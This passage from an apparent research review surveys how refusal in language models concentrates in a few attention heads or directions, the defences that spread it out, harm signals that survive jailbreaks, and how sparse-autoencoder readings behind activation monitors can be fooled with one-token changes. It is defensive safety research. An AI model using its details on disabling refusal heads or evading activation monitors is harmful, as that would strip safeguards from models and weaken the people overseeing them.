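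The training data may contribute to the concentration of refusal. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, studied a small open model, OLMo-2-1B, and linked its fragile refusals to the repetitive openings of the refusals in its training data. Similar openings lead to similar weight updates, which concentrate refusal in few dimensions. Labunets measured this with stable rank, the sum of a matrix's squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. With singular values 2, 1 and 1, the stable rank is 6/4 = 1.5. In controlled fine-tuning, more varied openings could raise the stable rank and make refusal harder to remove. It is not yet clear whether this works in much larger models or against ordinary jailbreak prompts.

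### Spreading refusal over more heads

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, looked for the same weakness in the attention heads of four models. They estimated how much each head contributed to the refusal direction and switched off those that contributed most. Llama-3-8B, for example, gave detailed harmful answers after they switched off 50 of its 1,024 heads. Many of the same heads ranked highly for all 50 harmful requests tested. Successful jailbreaks also reduced the combined contribution of the top eight heads, although different attacks affected different heads.

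To spread refusal more widely, they fine-tuned the models with attention head dropout. Whenever a model trained on a harmful request, the method silenced each head with a probability of 50% and doubled the output of the others, which keeps the average output unchanged. On harmless requests, all the heads stayed on. The training loss was

$$0.2\,\mathbb{E}_{H}\left[-\log \pi_{\text{drop}}(y\mid x)\right]+0.8\,\mathbb{E}_{B}\left[-\log \pi(y\mid x)\right]$$

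where $H$ contains 256 harmful requests $x$ with the original model's replies $y$, and $B$ contains harmless requests with its replies. $\pi$ is the probability that the model gives to a reply, and $\pi_{\text{drop}}$ is the same probability with heads silenced at random.

Dropout favors redundancy because a mechanism that needs many particular heads rarely has them all on. If refusal required eight heads together, it would be available only 0.4% of the time, compared with 99.6% if any one of the eight were enough.

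The table shows the percentage of harmful replies under four published attacks, before and after this training:

| Model | AutoDAN-GA | AutoDAN-HGA | SI-GCG | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 38.0 → 0.7 | 71.0 → 0 | 80.0 → 0 | 100 → 0 |
| Llama-3 8B | 100 → 0 | 100 → 1.3 | 74.0 → 0 | 100 → 0 |
| Qwen 7B | 100 → 0 | 100 → 2.0 | 81.0 → 0 | 100 → 2.0 |
| Qwen-2 7B | 100 → 0.7 | 100 → 21.0 | 75.0 → 8.0 | 100 → 4.0 |

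The models lost little ability. Most scores on seven tests changed by less than two points, and the largest loss was about 2.5 points, for Llama-2 on science questions. The models also did not become much more cautious. On harmless requests that look harmful, the refusal rate rose by two points for Llama-2 and stayed the same or fell slightly for the others.

These reductions are far larger than those from the SAE bottleneck, but Huang and colleagues report no control fine-tuned on the same data without dropout. Ten passes through 256 harmful requests might have strengthened refusal on their own. They say that dropout rates of 10% and 30% could lead to overfitting and a notable loss of ability, but not how well models trained at those rates resisted attacks.

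After training, harmful replies increased much more slowly as the researchers switched off the most important heads. This supports the claim that refusal had spread across more heads, but a model that simply refused more firmly might also tolerate losing more of them. The same missing control would help separate these explanations. The researchers also ran the attacks with their original settings. The "Adaptive" attack adjusts its prompts to a given model, but its inventors did not design it for head dropout. *The Attacker Moves Second* showed, through the failures of other defences, that near-zero success rates under such attacks do not establish worst-case robustness.

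### Training several independent refusals

Other defences apply a similar idea to directions. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) fine-tunes a model while randomly removing the refusal direction in different parts of the network, so that the model has to rebuild its refusals. Coalson and Hong repeatedly find the direction that refusal currently depends on, block it along with all those found earlier, and train the model to refuse anyway. After several rounds, the model should have multiple mechanisms that can each produce a refusal.

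Across five models and six attacks, this method reduced average attack success to 1.6%, which was 90% to 97% lower than without a defence. The trained models still answered 88.5% of harmless requests, more than with any other robust method in the comparison. Low attack success can come from refusing too much. On Llama-2-7B, one competing method reduced attack success from 14.2% to 2.2% but also cut compliance with harmless requests that resemble harmful ones from 72% to 30%. Coalson and Hong also found that jailbreaks could not fully suppress all the new directions at once.

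This supports redundancy more directly than the head-dropout result, because some of the rival methods also fine-tune models to refuse while a direction is missing. The rival methods differ in other ways too, such as their training replies, so the number of directions may not explain the whole advantage. The main result concerns attacks through the prompt, but someone who can edit an open model's weights has many more options.

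Existing defences seem less secure against such people. *Fool's Gold* (2026) surveys methods that protect refusal from removal and notes that one of them, which trains against a simulated removal, still had an escape rate of 49% to 68% in its own evaluation. It also cites evidence that evaluations are misleading unless researchers derive the attack again for the defended model. A direction that was decisive before training may matter little afterwards, so an attack on it could fail even if the model had a new weakness elsewhere.

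### Signals of harm that survive a jailbreak

A model may represent a request as harmful and still answer it. *Minionese* reports that Zhao and colleagues (2025) separated a direction for harmfulness from one for refusal, and found that a jailbreak could suppress refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful. *HARC* (2026) found that these directions diverge most in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B and suggests that some jailbreaks exploit this divergence.

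Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, traced this pattern to individual heads in Llama-3-8B and Llama-2-7B. They collected harmful requests that a model refused when asked plainly but answered inside a jailbreak prompt, which gave 176 pairs of prompts for Llama-3 and 378 for Llama-2. For each head, they measured how much it contributed to refusal and compared the distributions for harmless requests, plain harmful requests and successful jailbreaks. They counted two distributions as different if less than half of their area overlapped.

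Of the 416 attention heads analysed in Llama-3, 118 distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. A successful jailbreak left 80 of these roughly unchanged, suppressed 21 and made 17 respond more strongly. In Llama-2, where 480 heads were analysed, 43 stayed roughly unchanged, 20 were suppressed and 19 responded more strongly. Most of the heads that distinguished harmful requests therefore continued to signal harm in both models.

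Suppressing these heads was nevertheless enough to disable refusal. When Yin and colleagues suppressed eight of them on plain harmful requests, the share of harmful answers rose from about 0% to 95.0% in Llama-3 and 81.6% in Llama-2. Suppressing all of them raised the share to 99.5% and 83.7%, compared with 4.0% and 10.2% when the same number of random heads were suppressed. This control shows that the effect depends on which heads are suppressed. Huang and colleagues do not report such a control for their own ranking. Real jailbreaks may also disable refusal in other ways.

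Yin and colleagues found more than 60% of the suppressed heads in the first four layers, whereas Huang and colleagues had found the most important heads mainly in the middle and upper layers. Part of the disagreement may arise because Yin and colleagues analysed only the first 13 layers of Llama-3 and the first 15 of Llama-2, so they could not have found heads in higher layers. They also looked for heads that jailbreaks suppress, which are not necessarily the heads that contribute most to refusing a harmful request that contains no jailbreak.

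The signal that survives a successful jailbreak is weaker than on plain harmful requests, with average activity in the middle layers at about 56% of its original level in Llama-2 and 72% in Llama-3. Switching off the heads that respond more strongly to jailbreaks reduced the signal by a further 18% in Llama-2 and 14% in Llama-3, so these heads are one of several sources of the signal.

Those heads may be responding partly to the jailbreak text rather than the harmful request. Yin and colleagues divided each head's response between the words of the request and the surrounding text. The request had similar effects on the suppressed and strengthened heads, while the surrounding text pushed them strongly in opposite directions. A strengthened head might therefore be detecting wording typical of jailbreaks. Placing harmless requests inside the same jailbreak text would show how much of its response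 depends on the request being harmful.

A monitor can use the signal regardless of what it represents. Yin and colleagues built a detector that uses a broad set of internal activations and needs no training. They scored it with macro-F1, which accounts for both missed harmful inputs and false alarms and ranges from 0 to 1 (perfect). Over ten datasets, the detector averaged 0.888 with Llama-3-8B, compared with 0.797 when they used the model's own refusals as the detector and 0.880 for WildGuard, a model trained for this purpose. With Gemma-2B, the score rose from 0.470 using refusals to 0.853 using the detector. With Llama-2-7B, the detector reached only 0.752.

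The attack prompts in these datasets were designed to bypass a model's refusal, not this detector. An attacker who knew which activations the detector reads could try to suppress those too. That might be harder than suppressing a few heads if many parts of the model carry the signal independently, but the standard datasets do not test whether it is.

### Sparse encoding and redundant safety

In these results, "sparse" and "distributed" describe different properties. An SAE bottleneck changes how one layer encodes all its information, while head dropout changes how many components can carry out one function. For example, a layer could have 16,000 latents with only 50 active, and any of ten latents could trigger a refusal. Those ten are less than 0.1% of the total, so the layer could be very sparse and still have plenty of backup for refusal. Conversely, a dense layer could rely on a single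 direction for refusal, as many existing models nearly do.

The methods could still interfere with each other. All later heads receive the bottleneck's reconstruction, so if the SAE loses a faint sign of harm, backups in later layers may all lose it too. This might be why plain harmful requests to Llama-3 8B succeeded 26.1% of the time with an SAE and 18.8% without one. An SAE could also merge copies that always occur together into one latent, as may have happened in the dropout experiments of Bereska and colleagues. Refusal signals would be less likely to be merged if they were in different layers or could vary independently.

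An experimenter could test the combination by fine-tuning two copies of a model on the same harmful and harmless requests, one with head dropout and one without. The experimenter would then attack three versions of each copy: one with no bottleneck, one with an SAE, and one with a dense bottleneck that has the same reconstruction error as the SAE. Comparing the two copies would show what effect dropout has beyond that of ordinary fine-tuning, and comparing the SAE with the dense bottleneck would show what effect sparsity has beyond that of losing information. The experimenter would have to create new attacks for each of the six versions, and also test each version's ordinary ability and how often it refuses harmless requests.

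## Models trained or rebuilt to be legible

Some methods change a model, or how developers train it, so that people can follow its internal workings, whereas the refusal defences aimed to make language models safer. Researchers have tested the robustness of some of these more legible models by attacking them directly. The most ambitious method removes most of a transformer's connections. Researchers have measured the readability of the resulting models in detail, but apparently not their robustness.

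### Transformers with few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small language models on Python code while keeping most of the weights at zero. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They allow all the weights to be non-zero at first, then gradually fewer, until only about one in 1,000 is non-zero in the sparsest models. Each unit can then exchange information with only a few others, which discourages representations that spread one concept over many units.

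To measure readability, they looked for the smallest part of a model that can do a given task, which they call a circuit. They used 20 simple tasks, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they fixed as many components as possible at their average activation while keeping the error on the task below a set limit. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same overall error on code. The circuit for closing quotes has 12 components and 9 connections. Deleting a task's circuit and leaving the rest of the model intact severely damaged performance on that task.

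Activity also became sparser, partly because Gao and colleagues allowed only one activation in four to be non-zero in most parts of the model. They placed no such limit on the residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to, but its activity also became more concentrated as they removed more weights. Some of the sparsity was therefore a by-product of removing weights.

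Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run, and Gao and colleagues do not expect them ever to match the most capable models. For a fixed total number of weights, setting more of them to zero makes a model easier to interpret but less capable. Enlarging the model while keeping the number of non-zero weights the same makes it both easier to interpret and more capable. In more complex tasks, some concepts were still spread over several units that also had other functions.

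### Whether the circuits are faithful

A small circuit is useful only if the full model really works that way. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained similar models on simple stories and confirmed that weight-sparse models usually have smaller circuits. Drori then found four signs that the circuits can misrepresent the model:

- The search found a circuit for a nonsense task. It had to predict "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, and about 30 components were enough for more than 95% accuracy. The real task, predicting "he" or "she", took about 10.
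- One circuit lacked an attention pattern that the full model used to find the name in the sentence.
- Some units had different roles in the circuit and in the full model. One detected questions in the circuit, but its activity in the full model did not indicate whether a sentence was a question.
- Some circuits failed on new inputs that the full model handled well.

The last test used sentences with two names, in which the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences whose names had opposite genders. A circuit can solve these by choosing the pronoun that doesn't match the second name, but this always fails when both names have the same gender. The full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 81% on same-gender sentences, so it was not using this shortcut. Many of the 77 successful searches nevertheless found circuits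 that gave the correct pronoun a probability near zero on those sentences.

Part of the problem is layer normalisation, which rescales each activation vector to a standard size. If removing components shrinks a vector from length 10 to length 1, normalisation magnifies the remainder ten times more than before. A few surviving components can then do what originally took many. When Drori kept the scaling factors from the full model, the circuits became much larger. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) found the same effect in image transformers whose weights were pruned after training. Their circuits looked far simpler than the dense model's, but were slightly larger once the researchers fixed the scaling.

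These results are evidence against the way researchers extract circuits, and Drori does not take them as a judgment on weight-sparse training. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) supports the training method with a test that doesn't use circuits. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim set one weight at a time to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. They then had a language model write a short rule for when that weight matters, and checked the rule on new text. The rules were reliable for 15% of the non-zero weights in the model from Gao and colleagues and 9.6% in Drori's sparse model, compared with 1.5% in Drori's dense model and 0.4% in another dense model. Weight-sparse models therefore seem easier to read, though most of their non-zero weights still have no reliable explanation.

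### A missing robustness test

No published study appears to compare weight-sparse and dense transformers under adversarial attack, corruption or distribution shift. Jailbreak tests would be of little use on Gao and colleagues' models, which were trained only to continue Python code and have no refusal behavior to bypass.

The closest result is an attack that the researchers worked out by reading a circuit. The circuit predicts whether a Python list needs one closing bracket or two. A detector is active at each opening bracket, an attention head averages the detector's activation over all the text so far, and a later head predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. A nested list with two opening brackets in ten tokens gives an average of 0.2, so the circuit closes both. Lengthening the list to twenty tokens lowers the average to 0.1, and the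 circuit closes only one.

The full model failed on long nested lists, as the circuit predicted. It also closed one bracket too many on a simple list when a code comment before the list contained unmatched opening brackets. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists, so sparsity did not create this weakness. The example shows that a readable model can make attacks easier to devise, including attacks on unreadable models. It does not show which kind of model is more robust overall.

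Evidence from other networks suggests that weight-sparse training could make a model either more or less robust. It may reduce the overlap between features, and reducing this overlap made toy networks more robust. However, Barsbey and colleagues found that networks became more vulnerable when a few units or directions dominated a layer, and the few remaining weights of a sparse model could make it vulnerable in this way. Reading a signal from a single channel also loses the protection against random noise that averaging many copies provides.

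The models needed for a proper comparison of robustness in sparse and dense networks may already exist. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) describes transformers with about 416 million weights, trained to predict steps in computer-checked proofs, in five versions from fully dense to 90% sparse. Attacking all five, and comparing versions that solve the clean task equally well, would provide the first direct evidence.

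Developers can also leave the original model unchanged and build a sparse counterpart solely for interpretation. Gao and colleagues trained a weight-sparse model alongside a finished dense one, with learned links between their activations. By changing a channel in the sparse model that encodes the type of quotation mark, they could make the dense model predict the other type. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) approximate each weight matrix of a finished model by the product of two sparse matrices. This method takes far less computation.

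Such methods leave the deployed model exactly as robust as before. The risk is that an interpretation of the sparse version may not hold for the original. Yan and colleagues check how closely the two match on ordinary web text, but someone could still design text on which they differ.

### Penalising the input gradient

For image classifiers, one of the oldest methods aims at both readability and robustness. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, penalised the gradient of the error with respect to the input. In its basic form, training minimises

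$$L(\theta, x, y) + \lambda\,\|\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\|_2^2$$

where $L$ is the error on image $x$ with label $y$, $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. A small change $\delta$ to the image raises the error by about $\nabla_x L \cdot \delta$, so a shorter gradient limits the harm that a very small change can do. It can also make the network easier to understand, because people often use the gradient as a map of the pixels that matter to a decision.

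The networks resisted adversarial examples made for other models, and their gradients were easier to interpret. In an experiment, human raters also found the mistakes that attacks caused in these networks more reasonable than those of other networks. An attack had to make an image look somewhat more like the wrong class, much as Engstrom and colleagues later found for adversarially trained networks. But transferred attacks are weak tests, and gradient masking is an obvious concern because the method shrinks gradients.

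Later work makes masking a less likely explanation. *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) tested the method with mathematical bounds as well as attacks, found it competitive with adversarial training, and reported no masking. It also reduced the computation required by estimating the gradient's length from a tiny step along it. If a step of 0.01 raises the error from 0.50 to 0.53, the gradient's length is about 3.

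*Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) tested newer architectures on ImageNet. Penalising gradients on clean images alone gave more than 90% of the robustness of the best adversarial training, using 63% of the compute. This worked only with smooth activation functions. A likely reason is that the gradient of a ReLU network can change abruptly from one linear piece to the next, so a small gradient at one image doesn't mean the gradient is small at nearby images.

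### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts that people have named, such as "red wing" or "hooked beak", and then computes the class from these predictions alone. Developers train it on images with labels for both the concepts and the class. A user can see which concepts led to a decision and correct any that are wrong.

With the bottleneck, a change to the image can affect the output only by changing the predicted concepts, but an attacker who can change those concepts can directly change the output. Suppose the score for a class is three times the value of "red wing" minus twice the value of "striped breast". With values of 0.9 and 0.1, the score is 2.5. Lowering "red wing" by 0.5 and raising "striped breast" by 0.5 reduces the score to zero.

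In a direct test, *Are Inherently Interpretable Models More Robust?* (2025) compared models that predict the emotions in music. Under attack, the concept bottleneck model was significantly more robust than ordinary models and came close to adversarially trained ones. Adversarial training could make it even more robust, but with a greater loss of accuracy on clean music.

*Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) found a less favourable result with generated pictures of birds. It tested attacks on a pipeline that included the image generator, so the attacks could change either the generator's latent code or the concepts. The bottleneck model was more robust than a standard one to attacks through the latent code but less robust to attacks through the concepts. It had no general advantage under random changes to either. Earlier studies may have disagreed about concept bottlenecks because they attacked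 different parts of the system.

### Whether readability brings robustness

Methods that improve interpretability or robustness often improve both. Gradient penalties do, and adversarial training gives units that produce more recognisable images. One explanation is that networks use the non-robust features described by Ilyas and colleagues, which attackers can exploit and people do not notice. A network that stops using them should become both more robust and easier to understand.

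If this explanation is right, removing these features makes a network less accurate, because they help it predict the right label. But a network that keeps them may never be fully explained using concepts that people find natural, no matter how good the tools for interpreting it are.

Alternatively, interpretability and robustness may have a common cause. Gradient penalties and adversarial training both limit how sharply a network's output can change with its input, which could produce clearer gradients and greater robustness without either causing the other. If so, making a model readable in some other way, such as by removing weights, might not make it robust.

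Superposition would also link legibility and robustness, since overlapping features are both harder to read and easier to disturb. Critics cite experiments from 2022 that found deep, narrow networks more robust than shallow, wide ones. For the same number of weights, a deep, narrow network has fewer dimensions per layer, so if it packs its features more tightly, it should be easier to fool. Defenders reply that narrow layers need not have more superposition, because superposition depends on the number of features per dimension, and a deep network could divide its features among more layers. The experiments don't settle the question without a measurement of overlap in those networks.

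In most of the evidence, researchers train a network to resist attacks and then find it easier to interpret. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* comes closest to testing whether making a network more readable also makes it more robust. It forced gradients to concentrate on the edges in an image, and this alone produced significant robustness. But gradients that follow edges are only one kind of readability, and they do not imply small circuits, monosemantic units or named concepts. The concept bottleneck results also show that a model can be readable and still have a new weak point.

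### When the reading is easier to fool than the model

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) used only to read a model's activations does not change the model, but an attacker can target the SAE's readings. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) searched for changes to a single token of a prompt that would alter which latents were active in SAEs for two Gemma-2 models and Llama-3 8B.

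In Gemma-2 9B, changing one token of a harmful request left only about 20% to 30% of the originally most active latents among the most active. When the aim was instead to imitate an unrelated harmless prompt, one token nearly doubled the number of latents the two prompts shared. Attacks on individual latents switched off about 90% of their targets. These figures are averages over every position in the prompt, so an attacker who picked the best position would do better.

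Li and colleagues trained linear probes on the model's raw activations to check whether the model itself had changed. Each probe detected one general property, such as whether a request was harmful. The attacks raised the probes' miss rate by at most 4.5 percentage points. For harmful requests, the increase was 2.3 points with Gemma-2 2B, 0.8 with Gemma-2 9B and zero with Llama-3.

An SAE can be less stable than the model because it has to select which latents are active. Suppose it keeps the two largest of three values, 3, 0.52 and 0.50. If a slight change in the model's activations raises the last value to 0.53, the third latent replaces the second. Half of the active latents have changed, although the activations have hardly moved. The model's later layers barely respond to the change because their input is the raw activations, not the latents. A linear probe also avoids the problem because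 its output changes smoothly.

Near-ties cannot explain everything, because Li and colleagues also switched off some of the most active latents. To silence a highly active latent, an attack must move the activations a long way along the direction that the latent reads. The probes show that one broad property survived, but the activations may still have changed in other ways. Some changes in the latents may even have been correct, since replacing a word can remove a concept from the prompt.

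For comparison, replacing a word with a synonym, which should preserve the text's meaning, changed about 30% of the active latents but never switched the individual latents the researchers had selected. The overall set of active latents is therefore unstable even without an attacker, while individual latents are more stable until someone attacks them.

The comparison is also biased towards the probes, because the search targeted the SAE and might fool a probe too if aimed at one. The results show that SAE readings are easy to manipulate, but not that a monitor built on raw activations would withstand an attacker who knew about it.

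In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic's interpretability team has turned towards safety work with nearer-term uses, including monitors that inspect a model's activations. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their outputs may reveal less. Anthropic already monitors its deployed models with systems based on tools that translate activations into text, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

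Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a tool of this kind. It works differently from an SAE, so the attacks by Li and colleagues do not show how easy the tool would be to fool. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) cautions that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood.

### Possible side effects of legibility training

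Making models legible may also reduce interference between features. This is the most promising side effect, but the evidence for it is indirect. In toy networks, separating the features removed the adversarial examples. Gao and colleagues measured the size of circuits in their weight-sparse models, not the angles between features, and a small circuit could still contain overlapping features. Gradient penalties improve robustness directly, but the tests did not show that they do so by reducing overlap.

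The claim that these models are less robust to corrupted inputs is also an inference, and the evidence conflicts. Image classifiers with more class-selective units were less robust to noise and blur, but non-negative contrastive learning, which also makes units more specific, slightly improved accuracy on corrupted images. Neither result comes from a language model or from a network with few weights.

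The loss of capacity in weight-sparse transformers is well documented, but its effect on robustness is less clear. Bereska and colleagues found that networks short of capacity lost features when trained to resist attacks, so a legible model might have less room for the features that robustness requires. The effect may also depend on which dense model is used for comparison. A weight-sparse model could be as robust as a dense model of equal ability, yet much less robust than one trained on the same budget.

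There is direct evidence that an attacker can manipulate the readings from SAEs and concept bottlenecks. *Birds look like cars* (2025) shows that manipulated prototypes can also make explanations misleading in prototype networks, which classify an image by comparing it with stored examples. Concept bottlenecks resist this manipulation because their training ties each concept to a label.

Finally, legibility training might concentrate a safety function in fewer parts. There is no direct evidence of this, because nobody seems to have trained a weight-sparse model to refuse harmful requests and then tried to jailbreak it. The concern is an inference from the findings that deleting a small circuit can disable a task in a weight-sparse model and that many ordinary chatbots already depend heavily on one direction for refusal. If refusal became as compact as the circuit for closing quotes, developers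 could inspect all of it, but an attacker would have only a dozen components to disrupt. Developers could try to train several separate refusal circuits, each small enough to read, but that would use more capacity, which these models already lack.
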